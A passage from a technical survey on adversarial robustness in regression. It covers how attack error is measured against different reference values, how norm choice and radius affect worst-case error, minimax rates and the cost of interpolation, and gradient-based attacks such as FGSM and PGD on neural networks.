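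Hogg pointed out that v has to come from somewhere other than the model under test. This is possible for stellar spectra because physicists have models of stellar atmospheres, but many other applications have no such independent source. In *attacks efficiency* (2020), he reported that his collaborator Teresa Huang had found large differences in gradients between learned models, and also between the learned models and the physical ones. An attack of this kind depends on such differences, though the post gives no figures.

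In *Adversarial Attacks Against Linear and Deep-Learning Regressions in Astronomy*, Huang, Martin and colleagues compared attacks with random perturbations by measuring how far each moved a model's predictions from the original ones. They tested three models on 1,000 spectra, using attacks that took a single step along the sign of the gradient. At a step size of 0.01, the attack moved the predictions 6.92 times as far as random perturbations did for a linear regression and 6.93 times as far for AstroNN, a neural network. The ratio was 4.50 for The Cannon, a quadratic model that, unlike the other two, predicts a star's spectrum from its properties. Huang and colleagues concluded that The Cannon was the most robust of the three, but described the attacks as "not incredibly successful" compared with those on image classifiers.

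Their ratio shows how much the attacker gains by choosing the direction, but it is a poor measure of harm. A model twice as sensitive in every direction would have the same ratio. A perfect model of the prices of flats would have a ratio of about 1.56 against random perturbations that change each input by the same amount, because a well-chosen change moves the true price further than a random one.

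### Keeping robustness apart from accuracy

For optical flow, Schmalfuss and colleagues measure robustness against the original prediction, as the average distance between the motion vectors predicted before and after the attack. They don't use the true motion because that would also measure accuracy, which they want to keep separate since accuracy and robustness probably work against each other. Also, changing the frames changes their true motion, and the new true motion is unknown.

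They allow one exception, for attacks that paste the same patch in the same place in both frames. The patch does not move, so an evaluator can set the true motion there to zero. No such correction exists for attacks that alter the whole image, such as their own PCFA. Balda and colleagues face a similar difficulty with models that colour black-and-white images. Their formula compares the attacked prediction with the true colours, which they say are generally unknown.

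For the same two reasons, Schmalfuss and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately. Doing so also makes up for a weakness of their robustness measure, under which a flow model that always predicts no motion would be perfectly robust. In the earlier example, the accuracy figure would show that the constant and reversed models are inaccurate as long as the test inputs vary enough, since both models are wrong everywhere except at x = 1.

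Accuracy on test data can't reveal an error in a direction in which the data never vary. Suppose every flat in the training and test data is of average age. Least-squares regression that picks the smallest weights consistent with the data then gives age a weight of zero. The model can be perfectly accurate on the test flats, and misstating a flat's age won't change its estimate. But if a flat is 15 years older than average, the model overvalues it by €10,000, and only measuring the error against the third reference reveals this.

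Rocks and Mehta (2021), in *The Geometry of Over-parameterized Regression and Adversarial Perturbations*, show that this can happen whenever the training data do not cover some directions. They split perturbations of least-squares models into "adversarial directions", along which the prediction typically changes a lot, and "invariant directions", along which it does not change on average. The invariant directions come from the model's bias, which is its inability to express or learn part of the true relation. Invariance is therefore not evidence that the prediction should stay the same.

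Studies don't always say clearly which reference they used. In Meng and colleagues' formula, the attacked prediction must exceed the true output by τ = 0.2, but their results suggest that the experiments used the original prediction. The two drowsiness models started from different mean estimates, and the optimisation attack raised each mean by 0.200. If the experiments had measured from the true outputs, the attack would have moved both means towards the same value. Machiraju and Balasubramanian explicitly define their steering attack as a minimum deviation from the original prediction.

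### What the attacker has to know

Choosing a reference value also means assuming that the attacker has some idea of what it is, since they couldn't otherwise maximise the distance to it. Peng and Yang compare four measures of risk in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, which differ in the reference value and in what the attacker knows about it. Their recorded outcome Y is the true value g(X) plus random noise.

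| Risk | Reference value | What the worst attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and Yang's own | g(X), the noise-free true value at the original input | the model and g, or an estimate of g, but not Y |
| Output-aware | Y, the recorded outcome | the model and Y |
| Distribution shift | the outcome at the new input | the model and the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes |
| TRADES | the original prediction, with the ordinary error added separately | the model |

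TRADES is a method for training robust models. Its last entry follows from its formula, in which the attacker maximises a term that contains only the model's predictions. Peng and Yang justify their measure by arguing that in many applications neither the attacker nor the defender can see the future outcome. For absolute errors, they show that the output-aware risk exceeds theirs by at most the average size of the noise.

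They also prove a link between their risk and TRADES for squared errors. Let A be the model's ordinary squared error against g, B the largest squared change in its prediction under attack, and R Peng and Yang's risk, with all three averaged over the data. Then

(A + B)/5 ≤ R ≤ 2(A + B)

The upper limit follows from the rule (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². For the lower limit, R is at least A because the attacker may leave the input unchanged. R is also at least B/4, because either the highest or the lowest reachable prediction is always at least half the range away from the true value. Adding one fifth of R ≥ A to four fifths of R ≥ B/4 gives the lower limit. For the biased model at x = 1, A is 0.04, B is 0.09 and R is 0.25, just under the upper limit of 0.26.

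The link supports the advice of Schmalfuss and colleagues, since separate figures for accuracy and robustness determine the risk against the original true value to within a factor of ten. They do not determine the risk against the true value at the perturbed input. At x = 1, the constant model has A = B = 0 but a largest squared error of 0.09 against the true value at the perturbed input, while the perfect model has B = 0.09 and no error.

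Peng and Yang cite proofs that some distribution shift always does at least as much damage as an output-aware attack, but this doesn't hold under the paper's definitions. Without noise, the perfect model has no error after any shift of the inputs, but it has an error of 0.3 under the output-aware attack. The claim is true if each shifted input keeps its old label, but then the error is measured against a different reference value.

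### When the choice decides the result

The right reference depends first on whether the attacker changes the record or the thing it describes. The seller who overstates the floor area leaves the flat unchanged, so its original value is still the right answer. A perfect pricing formula would follow the false figures and overvalue the flat by €22,000. Its sensitivity to area is correct, but it exposes the buyer to a real loss, which is the error measured against the original label. If the owner builds an extension instead, the true price changes and the third reference is the right one. The same applies to an attacker who drives a car along a slightly different path, since this also changes where the car goes next.

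In *Plausible Adversarial Attacks on Direct Parameter Inference Models in Astrophysics*, Horowitz and Melchior (2022) attacked a neural network that infers the basic parameters of the universe from observed data. Because their perturbations changed only the record and not the universe itself, they could treat any shift from the original prediction as an error. The perturbations changed the power spectrum, a standard summary of how strongly matter clusters at different scales, by much less than its natural variability, yet the network's predicted distribution moved by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 1.05. A perturbation designed to resemble an unrecognised flaw in the measurements moved it by 0.98. Horowitz and Melchior warn that such a network could indicate new physics where standard methods would show no change.

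If the object itself may have changed, the choice of reference value depends on how T(ε) compares with τ. Suppose surveyors measure floor area to within 1 square metre, or 0.05 on the common scale, and the attacker may change only the area, by no more than this measurement error. The true price can then change by at most €2,000. If the tolerance is €5,000, the choice of reference matters only for models whose error is close to that limit. The data could hardly show which reference is right anyway, because an altered input that differs from the recorded one by less than the measurement error may be the correct one.

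At the radius that Nguyen and Raff use, 0.1 on every input, the true price can move by €7,500. A perfect model then fails a test with a tolerance of €5,000 if its error is measured against the original label or prediction, but passes with an error of zero if it is measured against the true value at the perturbed input.

The effect on training can be smaller. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) compares linear classifiers trained on perturbations that never change the true label with classifiers trained on perturbations that may change it. At a radius of 0.1, the two groups had comparable risks under attack, although training on label-changing perturbations in effect adds noise to the labels.

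Estimating T(ε) requires some knowledge of g, which most evaluators lack. For their defence, Nguyen and Raff approximate the change to expect near each training example by the difference between its label and its nearest neighbour's. During training, they penalise the model only when its prediction changes by more than that. The penalty compares the sizes of the changes and not their directions, so it would not detect the reversed model, although the ordinary training error would. Nguyen and Raff make no allowance for expected change when they test the trained models.

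## How do the norm and the radius change what a model can achieve?

For a linear model, a formula gives the exact worst error within a radius, so an evaluator doesn't need to search for the perturbation that causes it. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to study adversarial training. The formula holds for every norm, so it also shows the effect of changing the norm.

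### The worst error of a linear model

Let β be the list of weights, so that the prediction is xᵀβ, the sum of each input times its weight. The reference value is the original label y. A perturbation δ shifts the prediction by δᵀβ, and the absolute error becomes

|y − (x + δ)ᵀβ| = |(y − xᵀβ) − δᵀβ| ≤ |y − xᵀβ| + |δᵀβ|

The first term on the right is the ordinary error, which the attacker can't change. The second is the size of the shift, and its limit depends on the weights and on the norm that bounds δ. The dual norm of β combines the two:

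‖β‖* = the largest value of uᵀβ over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ 1

‖β‖* is the largest change in the prediction that a perturbation of size 1 can cause. Because the model is linear, a perturbation of size ε can change the prediction by at most ε‖β‖*.

The attacker can always reach this limit. Take the u that gives the largest value, multiply it by ε, and choose the sign that moves the prediction further from y (up if it was already too high, down if it was too low). The ordinary error and the shift then add up instead of cancelling. Squaring keeps non-negative numbers in the same order, so

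max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − (x + δ)ᵀβ)² = (|y − xᵀβ| + ε‖β‖*)²

Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022) give an explicit formula for the worst perturbation under any norm in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. If the error on the unperturbed input is zero, this perturbation and its negative increase the error equally. Ribeiro and colleagues extend the result from squared error to any convex loss that grows with the absolute error.

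Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022) point out in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* that the proof for the p-norms uses Hölder's inequality. The dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. An ℓ∞ attacker can use the full radius on every input, so the effect of the attack scales with the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm. An ℓ1 attacker has to divide the radius among the inputs and does best by using all of it on the input with the largest absolute weight, which gives the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the best ℓ2 attack changes each input in proportion to its weight.

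A linear model with coefficients β = (2, −1, 0.5) predicts 2 for the input x = (1, 1, 2). The true value is y = 1.5, so the clean absolute error is 0.5, and an attacker with perturbation radius ε = 0.1 should push the prediction up to increase the error.

| Bound on δ | Dual norm of β | Worst perturbation | Worst absolute error | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.85 | 0.72 |
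| ℓ2 | √5.25 ≈ 2.291 | (0.087, −0.044, 0.022) | 0.729 | 0.53 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.7 | 0.49 |

At the same ε, ℓ∞ attacks can add more error than ℓ2 attacks because the ℓ∞ bound allows more perturbations, not because ℓ∞ attacks are inherently worse. The ℓ∞ attack in the table has a Euclidean length of 0.173. An ℓ2 attacker allowed that length could add 0.397 to the error, more than the 0.35 that the ℓ∞ attacker adds.

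### Changing the units changes the attacker

If the first input is expressed in millimetres instead of centimetres, its value goes from 1 to 10 and its weight from 2 to 0.2, so the model makes the same predictions. If the evaluator leaves ε at 0.1, the dual norm for the ℓ∞ bound falls from 3.5 to 1.7, and the attack adds 0.17 to the error instead of 0.35. The model looks about twice as robust because a change of 0.1 in the first input is now a tenth of a millimetre instead of a tenth of a centimetre. Under the ℓ1 bound, the attacker also switches to the second input, which now has the largest weight.

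A radius is therefore meaningful only for a given scaling of the inputs. An evaluator can make the scaling explicit by giving each input its own radius εⱼ. The attack then adds the sum of εⱼ|βⱼ|. With radii of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.1 in the original units, that sum is 0.17, the same as after the change of units.

It is common to divide each input by its typical spread, which removes the dependence on units but makes the radius depend on the dataset. On the scale used for the flats, a radius of 0.1 allows the seller to misstate the area by 2 square metres, the distance by 50 metres and the age by 1.5 years. In a city where floor areas vary twice as much, the same radius would allow sellers to misstate the area by 4 square metres, although they may be no better at hiding a misstatement.

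Another option is the Mahalanobis norm, which uses the inverse of the data's covariance matrix to account for the inputs' variances and correlations. The size of a perturbation then doesn't depend on the inputs' units, and a change that goes against the usual correlations counts as larger. But the size does depend on the dataset, so it doesn't measure what a real attacker could do.

### More inputs make the same radius larger

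If each of d inputs may change by up to ε (an ℓ∞ constraint), the perturbation can have a Euclidean (ℓ2) length of √(d · ε²) = ε√d. The factor √d is 1.73 for three inputs and 388 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, which has 150,528 values. If that image's values are on a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 permits an ℓ2 length of 3.9, so a test with an ℓ2 radius of 0.01 would cover a far weaker attacker.

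The factor can also change which of two models looks more robust. Suppose one model puts a weight of 1 on a single input, and another puts a weight of 0.01 on each of 10,000 inputs. Both lists of weights have a Euclidean length of 1, so an ℓ2 attacker can shift either prediction by ε. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift the first by ε and the second by 100ε. An ℓ1 attacker can shift the first by ε and the second by 0.01ε, so under ℓ1 the second model is more robust.

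*Robust Linear Regression* (Dohmatob and Scetbon, 2023) calls an attack "genuinely small" if the ratio of its radius to the average norm of an input goes to zero as the input dimension d grows. If the input's coordinates are independent with variance 1, the average Euclidean norm is about √d, so a radius of √(d / log d) is genuinely small even though it grows without limit. If each coordinate has variance 1/d instead, the average norm is about 1, so the radius has to shrink to zero for the attack to be genuinely small.

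The definition concerns a limit, so it can't be used to decide whether 0.1 is small for a particular model with 13 inputs. Whether a radius counts as small also depends on the norm. With variance 1, the largest of d inputs grows only as fast as √(log d), but that is enough for a fixed ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 to count as small. The Euclidean length this radius permits, 0.1√d, does not count as small because it stays at a tenth of the input's length as d grows.

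### A small attack can do great damage

An attack that is small next to the input may still be large next to what the model has to predict. Dohmatob and Scetbon show this for inputs that follow a normal distribution and outcomes that equal xᵀβ₀ plus normal noise, where β₀ holds the true weights. Averaging the formula for the worst squared error over such data gives

adversarial risk = M + 2√(2/π) · ε‖β‖* · √M + ε²‖β‖*²

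where M is the model's ordinary mean squared error. The factor √(2/π), about 0.80, appears because the average absolute value of a normal error is 0.80 times its standard deviation. Setting β = β₀ minimises M, while setting every weight to zero minimises the dual norm, so the most robust model has to compromise between the two.

With 10,000 independent inputs of variance 1, true weights with a Euclidean length of 1, and no noise, the input vectors have an average length of about 100. An ℓ2 attacker with a radius of 1, which is 1% of that length, can shift the true model's prediction by 1, the standard deviation of the outcome. The true model then has an adversarial risk of 1, the same as a model that always predicts zero. Halving all the weights is optimal at this radius, but it lowers the risk only to 0.90. The true weights are optimal for radii up to 0.80, and predicting zero is optimal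 from 1.25 onwards.

These risks use the original label as the reference value, which suits an attacker who falsifies the record.

The norm matters even more when the weights are spread out. In another of Dohmatob and Scetbon's settings, each of d inputs has variance 1/d, and s of them have a true weight of 1 while the others have a weight of 0. If d is 10,000 and s is 1,000, again without noise, a typical input value is 0.01 in size. An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.001 can shift the true model's prediction by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, for a squared error of 1. Predicting zero every time gives a squared error of only 0.1. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.001, the true model's worst squared error is 0.001, a thousandth of the ℓ∞ figure.

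Accuracy and robustness are in real conflict under the ℓ∞ bound here. Halving the weights still leaves a shift of 0.5 and a squared error above 0.25, which is worse than predicting zero. Dohmatob and Scetbon prove that, up to a constant factor, the lowest possible adversarial risk comes from the weights that minimise

average of (xᵀβ − xᵀβ₀)² + ε²‖β‖*²

If those weights already meet a developer's accuracy requirement, the developer gains robustness without relaxing that requirement. They call this a "free lunch". A stricter requirement may force the developer to accept a higher adversarial risk.

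This analysis assumes that the true weights and the input covariance are known. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Robust Linear Regression: Gradient-descent, Early-stopping, and Beyond* (2023), works from a finite sample and proposes a two-stage estimator for every attack norm. The estimator's risk is within a constant factor of the best possible, plus an error from the limited sample.

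### Training against the bound

Adversarial training means choosing the weights that do best under attack on the training data. For a linear model, this amounts to minimising the average of (|yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ| + ε‖β‖*)² over the n training examples. Multiplied out, the quantity is

mean squared error + 2ε‖β‖* × mean absolute error + ε²‖β‖*²

Training against an attacker penalises large weights, and the attacker's norm determines the form of the penalty. Training against an ℓ∞ attacker penalises the sum of the absolute weights, as in lasso regression, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Training against an ℓ2 attacker penalises the Euclidean length of the weight vector, as in ridge regression.

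Both of Ribeiro's papers compare these methods on data from 442 diabetes patients, with ten inputs such as age, body mass index and blood measurements. As the radius or the penalty grows, ℓ∞ training and lasso produce almost the same sequence of weights. Ridge regression and ℓ2 training also produce similar weights at first, but ridge weights shrink gradually towards zero, while ℓ2 training weights all drop to zero at a finite radius.

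Ribeiro and colleagues prove an exact equivalence under three assumptions: the outcomes are not negative, each input averages zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its outcome. All errors then have the same sign, so the mean absolute error equals the mean outcome, whatever the weights. The middle term becomes a fixed multiple of ‖β‖*, which is a lasso penalty if the attack norm is ℓ∞. These assumptions exclude most practical models, because a fitted constant such as the 300 in the flat model leaves errors of both signs. The equivalence still holds approximately if the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero.

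The similarity ends when a model has more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights then fit the training data exactly, and the one with the smallest dual norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Ridge regression only approaches its ℓ2 version as the penalty vanishes. Adversarial training gives the minimum-norm interpolator at every radius up to a threshold:

ε̄ = 1 / (n · maxᵢ |αᵢ|), where α maximises αᵀy subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1

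Here X is the table of training inputs, with one row per example, and the norm is the one that limits the attacker's perturbations. The result requires that no row be a linear combination of the others.

A single example with y = 1 and an input of ℓ2 norm 1 shows why the change is abrupt. If the weights are a times the input, the worst error under an ℓ2 attack of radius ε is |1 − a| + ε|a|. Moving a from 1 towards 0 adds ordinary error at a rate of 1 and removes attack error at a rate of ε. The best choice is therefore a = 1, which fits the example exactly, for any radius below 1, and a = 0, which predicts zero, for any radius above 1. Ridge regression with a penalty of λ would instead set a = 1/(1 + λ), which changes smoothly with λ.

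With more examples, there is a range of radii between those that give an exact fit and those that make all the weights zero. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with outcomes of 1 and 0.5. Under ℓ∞ training, the weights are (1, 0.5, 0) for every radius up to 0.5, and all zero from 0.67. Under ℓ2 training, the two limits are 0.56 and 0.75. Training with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 gives exactly the same model as training with 0.01, so the training radius alone is a poor measure of the protection gained.

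The protection depends on the dual norm of the fitted weights. Ribeiro and colleagues bound how much an attack on new data can raise the minimum-norm interpolator's root mean squared error. Because the interpolator has no training error, the bound reduces to ε‖β‖*, or 1.5ε for the two-example model under ℓ∞. In their experiments, the threshold rose relative to the typical size of an input as they added features, and the interpolator became more robust. But if training uses ℓ2 and the attacker uses ℓ∞, the bound grows with the square root of the number of features, which may explain why other studies found that extra features made linear models more vulnerable.

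Ribeiro and colleagues found that the best radius for training need not match the one for testing either. They also derive a radius intended to improve accuracy rather than security. For a linear relation with fixed inputs, the lasso penalty that guarantees a certain accuracy is proportional to the noise level, so choosing it requires an estimate of the noise. The corresponding ℓ∞ radius does not require this estimate, because it depends on a ratio in which the scale of the noise cancels out. On data linking wheat genes to a measured trait, a radius chosen this way did about as well as lasso with a penalty tuned by cross-validation. This radius is calculated from the sample size, the number of inputs and their scale, and does not depend on what an attacker can change.

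### The limit for any method

Linear models are a narrow class, and a more flexible method might do better. In *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, Peng and Yang derive how well any method could do, using the minimax rate. For each method, take the true relation on which it does worst, and then pick the method whose worst case is least bad. The rate describes how that risk changes with the sample size n and the radius, ignoring constant factors. For squared error it is

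ε^(2·min(1, α)) + n^(−2α/(2α + d))

where d is the number of inputs and α is the smoothness of the true relation g. For α up to 1, smoothness means that g changes by at most a constant times the distance moved to the power α. At α = 1 its slope is limited. Larger values mean that g also has smooth derivatives.

The second term is the error from learning from n noisy examples without an attack. It shrinks slowly if there are many input variables and quickly if the relation is smooth. The first term is the square of T(ε), the most the true value can change within the radius. It appears because Peng and Yang measure the error against the true value at the original input. Smoothness beyond α = 1 doesn't reduce it, since even a straight line, which is as smooth as a function can be, changes in proportion to ε.

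The larger of the two terms dominates, so there is a critical radius below which the attack doesn't affect the rate. Above it, more data no longer improves the rate. With α = 1, the critical radius is n^(−1/(2 + d)). With one input variable, that is 0.1 for 1,000 examples and 0.01 for a million. With ten, it is 0.56 and 0.32, respectively. These figures leave out the constants and only indicate scale.

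In this result, the rate depends on the attack only through the largest Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed inputs. It is the same even if the attacker can move the input in just one direction. This is consistent with the linear results because Peng and Yang hold d fixed, so the factor of √d between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 bounds counts as a constant. For an image model that constant is in the hundreds, so the rate is a poor guide to choosing a norm.

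One method achieves the rate by dividing the input space into small cells and fitting a polynomial to the training examples around the centre of each. The usual neighbourhood size is best when the attack is weak, but when it is strong the neighbourhood should be about as wide as the radius, so that one mislabelled example has little influence on the predictions an attacker can reach. Peng and Yang also give a version that chooses the neighbourhood from the data without knowing ε or α, and its rate is worse by at most a logarithmic factor.

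The theorem assumes that inputs fill the unit cube, with a density that is nowhere close to zero or very high. This excludes datasets with empty regions and datasets whose inputs lie near a lower-dimensional surface, as images are often thought to do. The noise must rarely take extreme values, which excludes data with frequent large outliers. The theorem also excludes true relations that jump, such as a tax that applies only once the price reaches a fixed threshold. It assumes that the attacker cannot change the training data.

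### Why fitting the training data exactly is dangerous

Good ordinary accuracy doesn't guarantee the robust rate. Peng and Yang describe a model that is right everywhere except at a huge number of isolated, evenly spaced points. The average error is zero because a random input almost never lands on one, but an attacker with even a tiny radius can always reach one.

Models that fit noisy training data exactly have a similar weakness. Many neural networks fit their training data almost perfectly and still predict well on new inputs, and theory confirms that exact fitting need not worsen the ordinary rate. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, the same two authors show that it does worsen the rate under attack. They consider every method whose predictions stay within some margin η of all the training labels. The best such method has the rate given above plus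 an extra term:

average over x of the expected value of max (|noiseᵢ| − η)₊²

The maximum covers all training examples within ε of x, and the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. The case where the true relation is zero everywhere shows why the term appears. Each training label is then pure noise, and the model has to reproduce it to within η. The attacker moves the input to the training example within ε that has the largest noise, and the model predicts that noise.

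How much this costs depends on η:

- If η is at least a certain multiple of √(log n), the extra term is negligible. The largest of n normal noise values is itself of this order, so the model hardly has to fit the noise at all.
- If η grows more slowly than that, the risk falls more slowly than any power of n once the radius reaches about n^(−1/d).
- If η stays below a fixed multiple of the noise's standard deviation, the extra term is about n·ε^d for small radii, which is roughly the number of training examples within reach. From a radius of about n^(−1/d), the risk no longer converges to zero.

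With one input, α = 1 and 1,000 examples, a model that fits this closely keeps the ordinary rate only up to a radius of about 0.00001, compared with 0.1 for the best unrestricted method. At radii somewhat larger than n^(−1/d), its risk grows with the sample size, and always predicting zero would be better. Peng and Yang call this growth the "curse of sample size". For example, at a radius of 0.05, an attacker can reach about 100 of 1,000 evenly spread examples, and the largest noise among them averages 2.7 standard deviations. With 100,000 examples, the attacker can reach about 10,000, and the largest noise averages 4.0 standard deviations.

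The simulations that tested the theory used one input between −2 and 2 and noise with a variance of 0.5. The results below are median squared errors against the true relation, x³ − x, for 80 training examples.

| Method | Fit to the training labels | No attack | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | free | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, adjusted at the training points | within about 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
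| Same, adjusted at the training points | within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with singular kernel | exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm neural network | exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three rows give the clearest evidence because those models differ only at the 80 training points. They are equally accurate without an attack, but under attack the closest-fitting model has three times the error of the free model. The last two methods were inaccurate even without an attack, so their results are weaker evidence about the effect of fitting. On a second relation, at a radius of 0.1, increasing the number of training examples from 80 to 300 cut the free model's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular-kernel model's error from 1.233 to 2.246.

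The effect also appeared on real data. Peng and Yang trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower, with 300 cars for training and inputs scaled from 0 to 1. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the training data, the median error without an attack rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. The median error under attack at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042, although the figure after 1,000 passes varied a lot between random splits of the data. The error under attack was lowest after about 20 passes, sooner than the error without an attack reached its minimum, so stopping training early may help.

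The damage was less pronounced with all the available predictors than with two, as the theory predicts, because examples lie further apart in more dimensions. For 300 examples, n^(−1/d) is 0.06 with two inputs and 0.44 with seven, so a radius of 0.1 is above the first value and well below the second.

Distance between examples also helps to reconcile this result with adversarial training, which selects an exact fit at small radii. Ribeiro and colleagues study linear models with more features than examples, where the attacker may have no training example within reach. Peng and Yang fix the number of features and let the sample grow, so the attacker eventually has many examples within reach.

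Peng and Yang conclude that no change of architecture can make a closely fitted neural network optimally robust. They count a network as closely fitted only if its squared training errors, summed over the whole dataset, are no more than a constant times the noise variance, so a small average error isn't enough. The extra term vanishes if the labels contain no noise, as when a model learns to imitate a deterministic simulator. Exact fitting may still reduce robustness in that case, since *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* reports a higher adversarial risk for the minimum-norm interpolator than for regularised linear models.

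The protection from high dimension is uncertain too. If the inputs lie close to a surface with few dimensions, as successive frames of a video might, the training examples are much closer together than n^(−1/d) suggests. The density assumption excludes such data, so a developer can't use the theorem to determine how much an attacker can do with it.

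## How is the worst perturbation within the bound found in a neural network?

Evaluators have to search for a neural network's worst perturbation because the network's slopes change with the input. A formula is enough for a linear model, whose slopes are the same everywhere. Most search methods treat the network as linear over a short distance, take a step, and then recalculate the slopes.

### Replacing the network with its slopes

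For a small perturbation δ, Balda and colleagues approximate the network by f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ. The Jacobian J has a row for each output and a column for each input, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that input. In an earlier paper, they show how to calculate J for a layered network. They multiply each layer's weights by the slopes of its activation functions (the functions that its units apply to their inputs), then multiply the results for all the layers together. A white-box attacker knows the weights and activation functions, and so can calculate J.

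If the reference value is the original prediction, the attacker's problem becomes

maximise ‖Jδ‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Suppose a model has two inputs and two outputs. The first output responds only to the first input, at a rate of 3, and the second output only to the second input, at a rate of 1, so J = diag(3, 1). With a radius of 0.1, the worst perturbations are:

| Bound on δ | Worst perturbation | Change in the outputs | Length of that change |
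|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (0.1, 0) | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 |
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0) | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 |
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.316 |

An ℓ1 attacker does best by changing a single input. The change in the outputs is a sum of the columns of J, each multiplied by the change in its input, so its length is at most

|δ₁|‖J₁‖₂ + … + |δₙ|‖Jₙ‖₂

where Jₖ is column k. Under an ℓ1 bound, the absolute changes add up to at most ε, so this sum can't exceed ε times the length of the longest column. Spending the whole radius on that column's input reaches the limit. Splitting it evenly in the example, with δ = (0.05, 0.05), changes the outputs by only 0.158. For a greyscale image, the ℓ1 solution is an attack on one pixel. A colour pixel has three values, so Balda and colleagues add a constraint that confines the change to one group of entries.

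Under an ℓ2 bound, the best direction is the eigenvector of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalue, which standard software can compute. It matches the ℓ1 solution here only because each input affects a different output. If both inputs affected a single output, at rates of 3 and 1, the ℓ2 attacker would change both and shift the output by 0.316, while the ℓ1 attacker could still shift it by only 0.3.

The ℓ∞ problem is much harder when there are several outputs. At least one worst perturbation changes every input by the full ε, so only the signs need to be chosen, but n inputs have 2ⁿ combinations of signs. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Balda and colleagues instead use a greedy method, which adds the columns from longest to shortest and gives each the sign that best agrees with the running total.

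The greedy method is fast but isn't guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. If the columns are (3, 0), (0.1, 2.9) and (2, −2), it makes all three signs positive and changes the outputs by 0.52 at a radius of 0.1. Making the second sign negative would change them by 0.69 instead.

Even an exact solution of the linear problem may give the wrong change in the network's prediction. For example, if a model computes x², its slope at x = 0 is zero, so the linear approximation gives no change, but moving the input to 0.1 raises the prediction by 0.01. An evaluator should therefore run the network on the perturbed input and report the actual error.

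### Following the gradient

J is often too large to store. For a network that turns one 680 by 480 colour image into another, it has hundreds of billions of entries. Balda and colleagues avoid storing J by linearising the loss instead of the outputs. The loss is a single number that measures the error, so its gradient, g, has only one entry per input. The software that trains neural networks already computes such gradients.

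The best step for a linearised loss is the worst perturbation of a linear model, with g in place of the weights. Three common attacks use the ℓ∞ version, which changes every input by the same amount in the direction of the sign of its entry in g:

| Method | Steps | How it stays within the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | one step of size ε | the step is exactly as long as the radius |
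| Iterated form (I-FGSM) | N steps of size ε/N, with a new gradient each time | N such steps can't add up to more than ε |
| Projected gradient descent (PGD) | any number of steps, usually from a random starting point | a projection after each step |

Projection moves a perturbation that has left the feasible set to the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ bound, it clips each entry to between −ε and ε. Under an ℓ2 bound, it scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε. If pixel values also have to lie between 0 and 1, the attack can then clip them to that range. As long as the original image was within that range, clipping only moves pixels towards their original values, so the perturbation stays within the norm bound.

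A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose adding a and b to two inputs changes the prediction by 3a + b − 20ab, and the attacker wants to raise the prediction within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Both slopes are positive at the original input, but the slope for b turns negative once a exceeds 0.05.

| Method | Perturbation found | Rise in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.20 |
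| I-FGSM, 10 steps of 0.01 | (0.1, 0.01) | 0.29 |
| PGD started at zero, 21 steps of 0.01 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.40 |

FGSM calculates the gradient only once, so it doesn't account for the change in slope. I-FGSM does, but only after it has moved b in the wrong direction, and it uses its remaining steps to reverse that move. PGD can continue because the projection holds a at 0.1 while b keeps moving, and it finds the largest possible rise.

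The worst-case deviation is larger still. Lowering both inputs by 0.1 reduces the prediction by 0.60, and even FGSM finds this perturbation if it is set to minimize the prediction. An attack that maximizes the squared error may miss it, because the gradient of the squared error moves the prediction away from the label. If the prediction starts slightly above the label, the attack begins by raising it.

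When the reference value is the original prediction, the squared error is at its minimum of zero at the original input, so its gradient there is also zero and gives no direction for the perturbation. Balda and colleagues avoid this by moving to a random point within the radius before computing the gradient, as PGD does. If the model has a single output, another solution is to follow the gradient of the prediction, once to increase it and once to decrease it.

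Balda and colleagues tested these methods on three image networks, averaging over 20 images for each. Two were autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it, and the third added colour to greyscale photographs. On the colouring network, repeated linearisation lowered output quality by more than 10 decibels, which means the mean squared error grew more than tenfold.

The autoencoders were more robust. The one trained on small colour photographs withstood changes to a single pixel, but adversarial changes to 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image, did much more damage than random changes to the same number. The one trained on handwritten digits removed random noise but not an adversarial perturbation. Random noise is therefore a poor substitute for searching for the worst perturbation.

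### Why a search can only give a lower bound

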